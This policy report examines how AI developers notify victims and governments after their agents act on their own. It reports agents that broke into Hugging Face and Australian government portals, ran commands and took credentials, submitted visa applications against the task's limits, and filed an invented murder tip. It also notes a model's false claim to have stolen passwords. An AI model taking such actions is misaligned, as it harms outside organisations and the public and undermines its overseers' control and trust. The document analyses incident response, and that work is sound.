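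California comes closest, because its reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The centre helps with attacks on public bodies and infrastructure, and the office may pass reports to federal agencies. But the law doesn't oblige the office to forward anything, and a 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for an intrusion that took 13 hours to spread. The report could have arrived as late as 4 August, ten days after OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model. Only California's 24-hour reporting rule gets information quickly to someone who can use it, and that rule applies only when life is in danger.

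Victims may separately have to report incidents under the planned federal rule for critical infrastructure. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before that rule was in place, but it could say only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Officers would have had trouble building a case even if they had known OpenAI's name. As Fischer and Presta explain, the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and here the agents acted by themselves.

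A responder could still have helped by comparing information from the two companies. If OpenAI had told CISA on 5 July that its agents had seized an internal service and exchanged information about how to break into systems, a CISA analyst would have had good reason to call OpenAI when Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent on 16 July. Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server, and the two companies might have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents four days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but the agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained wide control of OpenAI's own research systems.

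The AI Office did not have enough information to have told a national cyber team which companies to warn. In November, four months after OpenAI's first notice, it was still asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Warning those companies still depends on the developer calling the national cyber agencies itself.

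## The Australian Medicare portal breach

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed older training and test runs to find other organisations its agents had affected. In August it found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia has its own cyber agency, but OpenAI did not contact the affected government body for another month.

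### What the agent did

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, provided it for researchers who wanted totals for health spending and drug subsidies. It held no records of individual patients.

OpenAI had asked an internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figure, then discovered a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public page, without a password. It read source code and other internal files, copied statistics and wrote its own files to the server. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive"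 and said it had since become public, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also accessed three other Australian agencies. The dates below come from *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Agency | What the agents did, by OpenAI's account | When OpenAI told it |
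|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands and took internal files | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Obtained settings and logs through a public crime map | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get past access controls, and downloaded data that appears to have been public | 24 September |

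On 24 September, Marles said that the agents had behaved at the last three much as a member of the public might (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI published the details about the exposed key and the attempts to get past access controls. So two weeks after the first notice, a senior minister was still giving the public a reassuring but incomplete account.

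### From the break-in to the prime minister

Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on them in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dates are in Australian time, so the break-in is dated 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

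| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles but doesn't mention it |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the reported flaw is real |
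| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays Guardian Australia's report of the meeting on 1 September. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the part of the Australian Signals Directorate that helps victims, was the obvious agency for OpenAI to call.

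### Three delays

News of the portal breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, the sum of three delays with different causes.

#### 54 days before anyone noticed

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia detected the break-in when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese has asked investigators to find out why the government's systems missed it. OpenAI discovered the break-in only by searching through billions of runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that in early October OpenAI was still spending more than $500,000 a day on the search.

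A contact arranged in advance would have done little to shorten this delay, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report. It might have helped after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, when an Australian official with a contact at the company could have asked it to search for Australian government addresses first. OpenAI needed better monitoring of its agents to find the break-in in June.

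#### 29 days before OpenAI sent a notice

OpenAI chose to wait while it investigated. The meeting on 1 September shows that it already had access to senior people in Canberra, though Altman may not have known about the breach. An informal early call to a named contact might have felt less momentous than a formal notice to a foreign government. But OpenAI mainly lacked an internal rule requiring staff to notify the affected party before they had finished investigating.

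#### Nine days before the news reached the right officials

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and didn't notice the email until 35 hours after it arrived. A weekend followed, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about it on the fifth day.

The email's wording probably slowed the response too. OpenAI said it was about a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated it as one by first testing whether the flaw existed, which is a sensible way to handle a stranger's bug report. But the email also disclosed that a model had already used the flaw to run commands on a government server, so staff needed to investigate the break-in and call the cyber agency quickly. CISA has separate channels for vulnerabilities and incidents to prevent this sort of confusion, and OpenAI could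 have prevented it with a different subject line.

A prearranged contact would have removed most of this third delay. Albanese complained that the notice came late and went to a public mailbox. The mailbox caused less than nine days of delay, since the agency needed part of that time to check the claim, and OpenAI had already spent more than three times as long deciding to write.

### Whether to wait for the facts

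OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. There is a reasonable case for checking before notifying. An agent's logs can be wrong, as Anthropic found when Claude claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, and if many of those notices had been false alarms, security teams would have learned to ignore them. A mistaken report that an AI had hacked Medicare could also have frightened millions of people about their medical records.

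That last concern is a good reason to call early, because OpenAI knew what its agent had tried while Services Australia knew what was on the server. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, and it presumably took the company some time to reach that conclusion. Services Australia could have ruled out access to patient records in minutes, because it knew that the portal held none.

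Even after a month of checking, the notice was inaccurate. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which are passwords or keys that can open other systems. OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia has to replace any stolen credentials before somebody uses them. If OpenAI had written in August that it didn't yet know whether the model had accessed any, the agency could have replaced all its credentials as a precaution.

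The flaw stayed open throughout those 29 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Server logs that would show who had visited the portal may also be deleted over time. A false alarm would have taken up perhaps a day of the Services Australia security team's time. OpenAI should have notified Services Australia as soon as it had good reason to believe that an agent had run commands on the server, and listed what it still didn't know.

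Government agencies can also be slow to report breaches. A federal audit found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those reports concerned personal data and went to a regulator, so they aren't a direct comparison. But they suggest that an organisation left to decide when it knows enough to report will often report late, which supports setting a short fixed deadline.

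Legal risk may also have made OpenAI cautious. The government's inquiry will consider whether the company committed a crime, and a lawyer would be wary of admitting to a break-in before knowing how serious it was. Australia's 2024 law on incident reports to the Signals Directorate might offer some protection, but developers should ask beforehand whether it covers a company whose own agent caused the incident. OpenAI still faced an inquiry after waiting, and the government also complained about the delay.

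### OpenAI's apology and testimony

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the response. The company said it had added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It also promised credits to help Australian organisations pay for cyber defence, and a taskforce of independent Australian experts. By the end of the year, the taskforce is due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents. Because OpenAI is setting up the group that will advise on how companies like itself should report, the government will also need advice from elsewhere.

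Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately, give regular updates and review agents' test runs back to November 2025. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

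Kwon told the committee that OpenAI should also go through "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government hear about an incident. He agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it, since it could have kept quiet and probably nobody would have known. A government that wants more such disclosures has to be careful not to treat the first one too harshly.

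Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would report any such case within days or sooner. That is a useful standard to hold Anthropic to, though the company hasn't yet had to meet it in Australia.

### A hypothetical replay with a named contact

The following scenario is hypothetical. Suppose OpenAI's response plan had listed a named officer at the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a deputy and a phone line staffed at night, and had told staff to call within a day of finding that an agent had entered an Australian system.

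On the afternoon of 11 August in San Francisco, which is the morning of 12 August in Canberra, an OpenAI analyst finds the break-in and calls the officer. She names the portal and gives the time, the method and the internet addresses the agent used. She says that OpenAI doesn't know whether the agent took any credentials. She also emails Services Australia, with a subject line mentioning a break-in.

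The officer calls the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, whose operations centre works around the clock. In September, the agency's staff confirmed the flaw within about two days of starting to check, so in this scenario they would probably confirm it by 14 August. The staff take the portal offline, save the server's logs and replace every credential stored there. The officer tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who briefs ministers. When OpenAI finds traces of its agents at the other three agencies, the analyst calls the same officer again, and New South Wales doesn't have to wait until 18 September. By 1 September, Marles knows enough to ask Altman about it in person.

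In this version, the Australian Cyber Security Centre learns of the break-in 34 days earlier than it really did. If OpenAI had the same contact but still waited until 10 September to call, the centre would learn of it only five days earlier, so most of the gain comes from the instruction to call before the investigation ends. Neither version prevents the break-in or shortens the 54 days before OpenAI discovered it.

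The phone line has to work at night because of the time difference. OpenAI sent its real email at mid-morning in San Francisco, and it arrived at 2.42 am in Canberra, when a named officer who works only office hours would have been asleep.

### What Australia has done since

Services Australia has closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet leads a taskforce with the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce is examining the breach and the legal questions it raises. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it will also judge whether the government's own procedures suit AI incidents. Those procedures need review, because four of the nine days in the third delay came after Services Australia had told the country's cyber agency.

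The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The developer and the agency could also agree in advance who will speak first and how long the other will wait.

The government is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome such a duty. The federal auditor had earlier recommended that Services Australia receive timely notice when another organisation loses data such as Medicare numbers, but that would not have helped here because the agent took no such data. A new duty would have to apply to any unauthorised access, regardless of what the agent took. It should also require developers to send the first report to both the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the affected agency, since a developer overseas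 can't be expected to know which inbox each department monitors.

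## AI agents on American government sites and the federal notification route

On 25 September 2026, a day after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached American government websites. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that its models had sent invented information to government bodies, including the Philadelphia police. The White House then told AI developers that they must report such incidents, and three federal agencies published guidance on handling them. Developers still have no single place to report to, so they have to work out which agencies to contact for each kind of incident.

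### OpenAI's September disclosure

OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. The review seems to be the same search of old runs that found the Medicare breach. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude into government systems (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*, 2026).

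"Interacted" could describe an agent that loads a public page or one that runs commands on a server, as happened in Australia. An agency needs no warning about a page load but would want to hear within the hour about commands run on its server. Developers can avoid this confusion by listing in the first notice what the agent did, such as the pages it requested, the commands it ran and the files it copied. An agency that receives only a summary should ask for the transcript, or it may reassure the public too soon, as Australia's government did.

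### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic found its cases by rereading transcripts, the records of what its Claude models did in each test. The review began in July with hacking tests, where internet access is supposed to be off, according to a company post quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic later extended the review to tests that allow Claude online. It first looked for incidents as serious as the three break-ins it had disclosed in July, found no more, and then searched for milder cases.

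In one of these, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The model couldn't use the practice copy, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic didn't name the agency, but the State Department said one of the company's test models had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, which are for temporary stays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the two accounts as the same episode, and they probably are.

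One application arrived in May and the other 19 in August. PJ Media dates the August applications to 2025, but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to 2026.

The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked its systems. All 20 were incomplete, so they were very unlikely to lead to a visa. The repetition is more worrying than the harm, because Anthropic might have fixed the test before Claude sent the other 19 applications if it had noticed the one in May.

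Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October. The State Department was the right recipient because it could find and discard the applications. CISA would have had no intruder to remove, and the FBI would have had no obvious suspect, since no person had told the model to send real applications.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, during a test on randomly selected websites, Claude came across PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects information about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone in the area at the time who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

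Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. These instructions didn't specifically rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only "producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

According to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, a filter flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that reviews tips for investigators. The department found no sign that anyone had entered its systems, but called the delay in telling the city "unacceptable". A tip that got past the filter could have led detectives to question an innocent person who fit the description.

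The delay was 81 days, longer than the two months the police described. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to tell the police. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI noticed sooner, after 54 days, but took longer to report it, another 29 days.

Other developers also have trouble noticing such incidents. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because researchers have too much data to sift through (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

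The nine days are harder to excuse, because the police could have dealt with the tip after a short phone call. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and the cases became public on 9 October. These dates suggest that it prepared the notices alongside its public report. It would have been better to send each notice as soon as staff confirmed the case, since the notice to the Philadelphia police did not depend on the visa applications.

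On 6 October, Anthropic's Dave Orr promised the Australian parliament prompt reports of unauthorised access. The company had by then known about the false tip for eight days, but the promise didn't cover it because it wasn't unauthorised access. A response plan should still set the same deadline for reporting false information as for reporting break-ins, because officials may act on what an agent tells them.

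Once Anthropic did make contact, it handled the matter fairly well. Its representatives met the police the next day, and the company said it had stopped the test responsible and added a check to future tests. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic also informed the White House and every agency involved.

### A demand without a law behind it

The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had announced on 4 October. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as the force's head. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump's announcement didn't say what authority the group would have.

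On 9 October, the Force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. It also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

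Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the Force left out most of what a company would need to comply with a legal duty:

- **A legal basis.** News accounts of the statement cite no law that lets the Force demand reports. Kupor later pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such laws can make a company pay for harm, but they don't generally require it to tell the government that an agent has left its task.
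- **A channel.** The same accounts mention no telephone number, form or address. The Force gave somebody the job of building a reporting system only at its first formal meeting, six days later.
- **A penalty.** PJ Media and RMF24 both point out that the Force didn't specify any.
- **A threshold.** Developers were supposed to report "incidents", but it isn't clear whether that includes an agent that tries to reach a government site and fails.

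The strongest evidence that reporting was not already mandatory came from Clayton. MeriTalk reported on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. The October demand is therefore best understood as political pressure.

Developers still have good reasons to comply. Kupor said the Force would coordinate with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The head of the FTC also helps to lead the Force. Legal experts in the same article doubt that hacking and product liability laws will be easy to apply to AI developers, but even an investigation that ends without a penalty can occupy a company for months.

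Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and "patch their systems". That instruction makes sense after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it fits the visa case poorly. The model apparently used a public form in the ordinary way, so fixing Anthropic's test was more important. A reporting process designed only for hacking would miss that kind of incident.

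### The system Emil Michael is supposed to build

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. The Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

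The Force has since urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so a developer's lawyers should get the government's own text before relying on this. If the account is right, the Force has moved somewhat from the threats it made in October towards rewarding companies that report incidents.

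In early December, officials met AI companies to discuss the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits that several of them had signed with Trump in September. The companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping to the accord. Auditors may find incidents that a developer has missed, but they can't warn an affected waterworks or replace its passwords.

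There was still no public sign in early December of a working channel from Michael's project. Three choices will decide how useful it is:

- **Which jailbreaks count.** Users try to trick chatbots all the time, and most successes produce nothing worse than a rude poem. The system could ask only for jailbreaks that give real help with serious harm.
- **Who receives a copy.** Michael works at the Pentagon, and none of the Force's four leaders comes from CISA, so the system should forward reports of break-ins to CISA and the FBI automatically.
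- **Who reads reports at night.** An early warning that waits for office hours gives an agent time to reach more systems.

Until the system exists, a developer should contact the affected agency directly and use the established routes to CISA and the FBI when an AI agent has broken into something. The developer can also send the White House a copy of its report, as Anthropic apparently did, but that copy shouldn't replace the other reports because the Force's published plans don't include removing intruders from networks.

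### The October definitions

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the ten key practices for control incidents used in earlier sections. The work had begun before the visa case. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. The practices are voluntary, and they give developers a written definition of what to report, which the Force's demand lacked.

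NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one or more AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set these limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

The two Anthropic cases test the wording well because neither involved hacking.

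| Part of the definition | The visa applications | The police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | Met, because Anthropic had asked the model to use a practice form | Probably met, because the test called for using websites but not for contacting the police |
| Breaches an explicit or implicit limit | Met, because the practice copy marked the limit of the task | Arguable, because no instruction banned forms, though inventing a witness statement surely broke an implicit rule |
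| Significant | Unclear, because the forms reached a live federal site but the department processed none | Unclear, because the spam filter stopped the tip |

The agencies don't define "significant", and they list severity scores as future work. But they give "unauthorized communications or interactions with external parties" as an example of a control incident. A false tip to the police fits that description, so a developer would have trouble arguing that only break-ins count.

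An "SI control near-miss" presents only "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The visa case might have been a near-miss if the practice form had failed, the real website had been within reach, and the model had stopped to ask for help. The agencies want to hear about near-misses as well, so a developer doesn't need to decide whether an action was significant before writing to them.

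#### Why attackers' instructions don't count

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. This excludes prompt injection and agents running on a backdoored model, which an attacker has altered to misbehave on a secret signal.

The exclusion separates two kinds of event that call for different responses. When an attacker has taken over an agent, responders can use existing cybersecurity guidance to find and close the attacker's way in. There may be no attacker when an agent leaves its task by itself, and the developer has to look at the agent's training, instructions and barriers. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports could show which control failures recur, and this would be harder if the collection mixed the two kinds of event.

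The exclusion covers only actions that the attacker directed. Suppose an attacker's hidden text tells an agent to copy one file from a waterworks, and the agent then breaks into two more utilities that the attacker never mentioned. The attacker directed the theft but arguably not the later break-ins. A developer should report both and let the agencies decide how to classify them.

### Reporting under practices 8 to 10

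The last three practices deal with affected parties, government and the public. National Law Review gives the most detailed summary of them. The table applies the practices to the visa case, although Anthropic reported that case before the practices came out.

| Practice | Who should hear | What the developer sends | In the visa case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Coordinate with Affected Parties | Everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target | Timelines and transcripts | The State Department gets the date of each application and the transcripts |
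| 9. Notify Government (legal duties) | CISA, law enforcement and anyone else the law names | Whatever the law requires | Probably nothing, because the agent hacked no system |
| 9. Notify Government (voluntary) | CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | The agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | They learn why the model left the practice form |
| 10. Share Information Publicly | The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate | Anthropic publishes a report |

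Practice 8 is especially useful when an agent passes through one organisation to reach another. A company whose server the agent used only to reach the final target should also get a warning, since it may have the same vulnerability.

The legal part of practice 9 is weaker than it looks, because the 72-hour deadline in CISA's critical infrastructure reporting rule isn't in force without a final rule. The government moved its target for the rule from May 2026 to September, but late that month it had given no update on whether it would meet the new date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. About 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon under a contract clause, so a developer that sells to the military should check whether the clause covers its test systems.

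A developer short of staff time can reasonably send the legally required reports before the voluntary ones, but one with enough people should send both at once. CAISI may recognise a failure that another developer has already reported, and waiting for the legal deadline could delay the voluntary report by 15 days in California.

Practice 10 calls for publishing details "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The developer should agree on the timing with the affected agency. If an agent has found a way into a government server, publishing the method before the agency has fixed the vulnerability would help other intruders. The false tip involved no such vulnerability, so Anthropic had little reason to wait.

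Some earlier precautions would have helped prevent both cases. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend clear instructions about a task's limits and, where possible, an allowlist of permitted internet addresses. An allowlist containing only the practice site would have blocked the visa applications. An allowlist would have suited the Philadelphia test less well, because that test relied on randomly selected websites, but Anthropic could have blocked the agent from submitting forms.

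The agencies also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report trouble to the developer. The police couldn't have used one in July because the tip included no name or contact details and they didn't know it came from Claude. Developers could have their test agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and give an address for complaints. An agent that had left its task might stop identifying itself, but the tip shows that an agent can cause trouble without trying to hide.

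The federal government now has two overlapping efforts. Michael's system is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks as well as rogue agents, while the key practices cover only control incidents. It is unclear from either whether a report under one will satisfy the other. A developer should write one factual account and send it to both once Michael's system has an address.

### Bills in Congress

Some bills before Congress would turn the October demand into a legal duty. Another bill, according to coverage that Johnson cites, would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on METR, Redwood Research and a few similar groups to examine their incidents. A federal investigator could address that complaint by choosing its own questions and dates, whereas OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood study to one week in July. But investigations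 take months, so developers would still need someone to call as soon as an incident begins.

The October bill for an AI team inside CISA would come closer to meeting that need, though not quickly. A broad reporting law also seems unlikely soon because, according to El Cronista, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. For now, developers have to plan around the state and European deadlines and treat the federal requests as voluntary.

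### Misuse falls outside the guidance

The key practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. TechRadar notes that none of the outside organisations known to have been affected was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document has no instructions for the State Department or the Philadelphia police.

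Misuse is excluded because a control incident must be "uninstructed". In the waterworks case, the customer told the model what to do, so it wasn't a control incident even though it was a crime. The same is true if a user asks a model to help make a virus more dangerous or to write thousands of fake news articles. The developer could still tell CAISSI about such cases, but the voluntary reporting route was not designed for them.

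The Force's demand is broad enough that it might cover such users, especially if they needed a jailbreak. The Force also plans to cover biosecurity in a report on AI risks. But the demand doesn't specify which health or security official a developer should contact about a dangerous request.

Besides its possible guidance on misuse, NIST plans a community for people who manage AI incidents, which could hold workshops and tabletop exercises, according to MeriTalk. Developers could use these to meet officials before they need their help. In early December, NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* still listed only the October version of the key practices, so a developer that finds a user designing a pathogen must look elsewhere for instructions.

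## Who would respond to a suspected biological threat

A developer that suspects a user of trying to make a biological weapon should normally call the FBI first. State health departments and the CDC lead the medical response once people may have been exposed to a pathogen, and the Department of Agriculture handles animal and plant diseases. As far as the public record shows, no government has had to respond to a biological incident in which someone used AI, so developers have to work out whom to call from the general arrangements for biological emergencies.

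### The closest public cases

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of these questions concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). People also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok such questions. Mediafax's *WSJ* reported that it was unclear whether they wanted a weapon or were only testing the chatbots.

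Experts in biology and terrorism later read some of the ChatGPT conversations and found several answers worryingly accurate, according to DonanımHaber's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. But building a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police, according to people cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. One of the banned users had asked how to make a poison and said something about killing his parents, according to Mediafax. If that is right, OpenAI should have called the police, who could have checked on the parents without any expertise in biology.

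The closest criminal case also involved poison. In October 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested a woman on suspicion of trying to murder her husband. An officer alleged in an affidavit that she had asked ChatGPT about dangerous drugs and toxins, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police, who began investigating after the husband went to them.

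Local police were the right agency for a suspected poisoning in one household, but responding to a pathogen that can spread from person to person requires specialists, who need to be involved before a victim comes forward.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic call the authorities

OpenAI says it contacts law enforcement about a user if the danger is imminent and credible, according to IBTimes UK. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes one such report. In March, a man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

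The man had named a victim, a deadline and a place. Imminence is a poor test for pathogens because someone preparing a biological weapon may mention none of these for months, and it may be too late to contain the danger by the time it is plainly imminent.

Reporting every alarming question would be a mistake too. Students, novelists and vaccine researchers have reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and hundreds of weak reports could cause an agency to miss a serious one. The law also limits which user data a developer may hand over without a court order.

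Anthropic has been vaguer than OpenAI about when it would call the authorities. It writes in its misuse reports that it shares intelligence "where appropriate", but an employee deciding whether to call the FBI needs a clearer rule.

Anthropic and OpenAI both grade how much their models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. The grade can change with each new model, and companies publish it in the model's system card, a safety report released with the model.

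These grades determine a model's safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, but not when staff should call the authorities. They are still useful in an emergency, because a user who has got past the safeguards of a highly graded model is more worrying than one whose questions the model refused.

No federal law requires a developer to report a user who asks for help with a biological weapon. California's 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply if the user has only asked questions, because it covers only a "critical safety incident". A House bill introduced in June 2026 would make developers report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to DonanımHaber. Specialists at NIST, which is part of Commerce, could study how the safeguards failed. But nobody at Commerce could search the user's home, and seven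 days is far too long to wait if they already have the material.

### How DNA companies report suspicious orders

DNA synthesis companies faced a similar problem long before chatbots, because a customer may order part of a dangerous pathogen's genetic material. Before the government had written any guidance for these companies, the FBI invited people from industry, universities and government to a meeting to set up lines of communication, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

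The health department, HHS, then drafted voluntary advice in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). It issued a final version in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The company checks the customer's identity and compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If something looks wrong, staff ask the customer what the material is for and check the answer, for example with his university.
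3. If the explanation holds up, the company fills the order. If it doesn't, the company holds the order back and contacts the weapons of mass destruction (WMD) coordinator at the nearest FBI field office.
4. The company keeps its records for years, so that investigators can look for earlier orders.

The company reports any concern it cannot resolve, and it doesn't have to show that an attack is imminent. An AI developer could use the same test for pathogens. A trained reviewer would look for an innocent explanation, and the developer would call the FBI if the reviewer couldn't find one.

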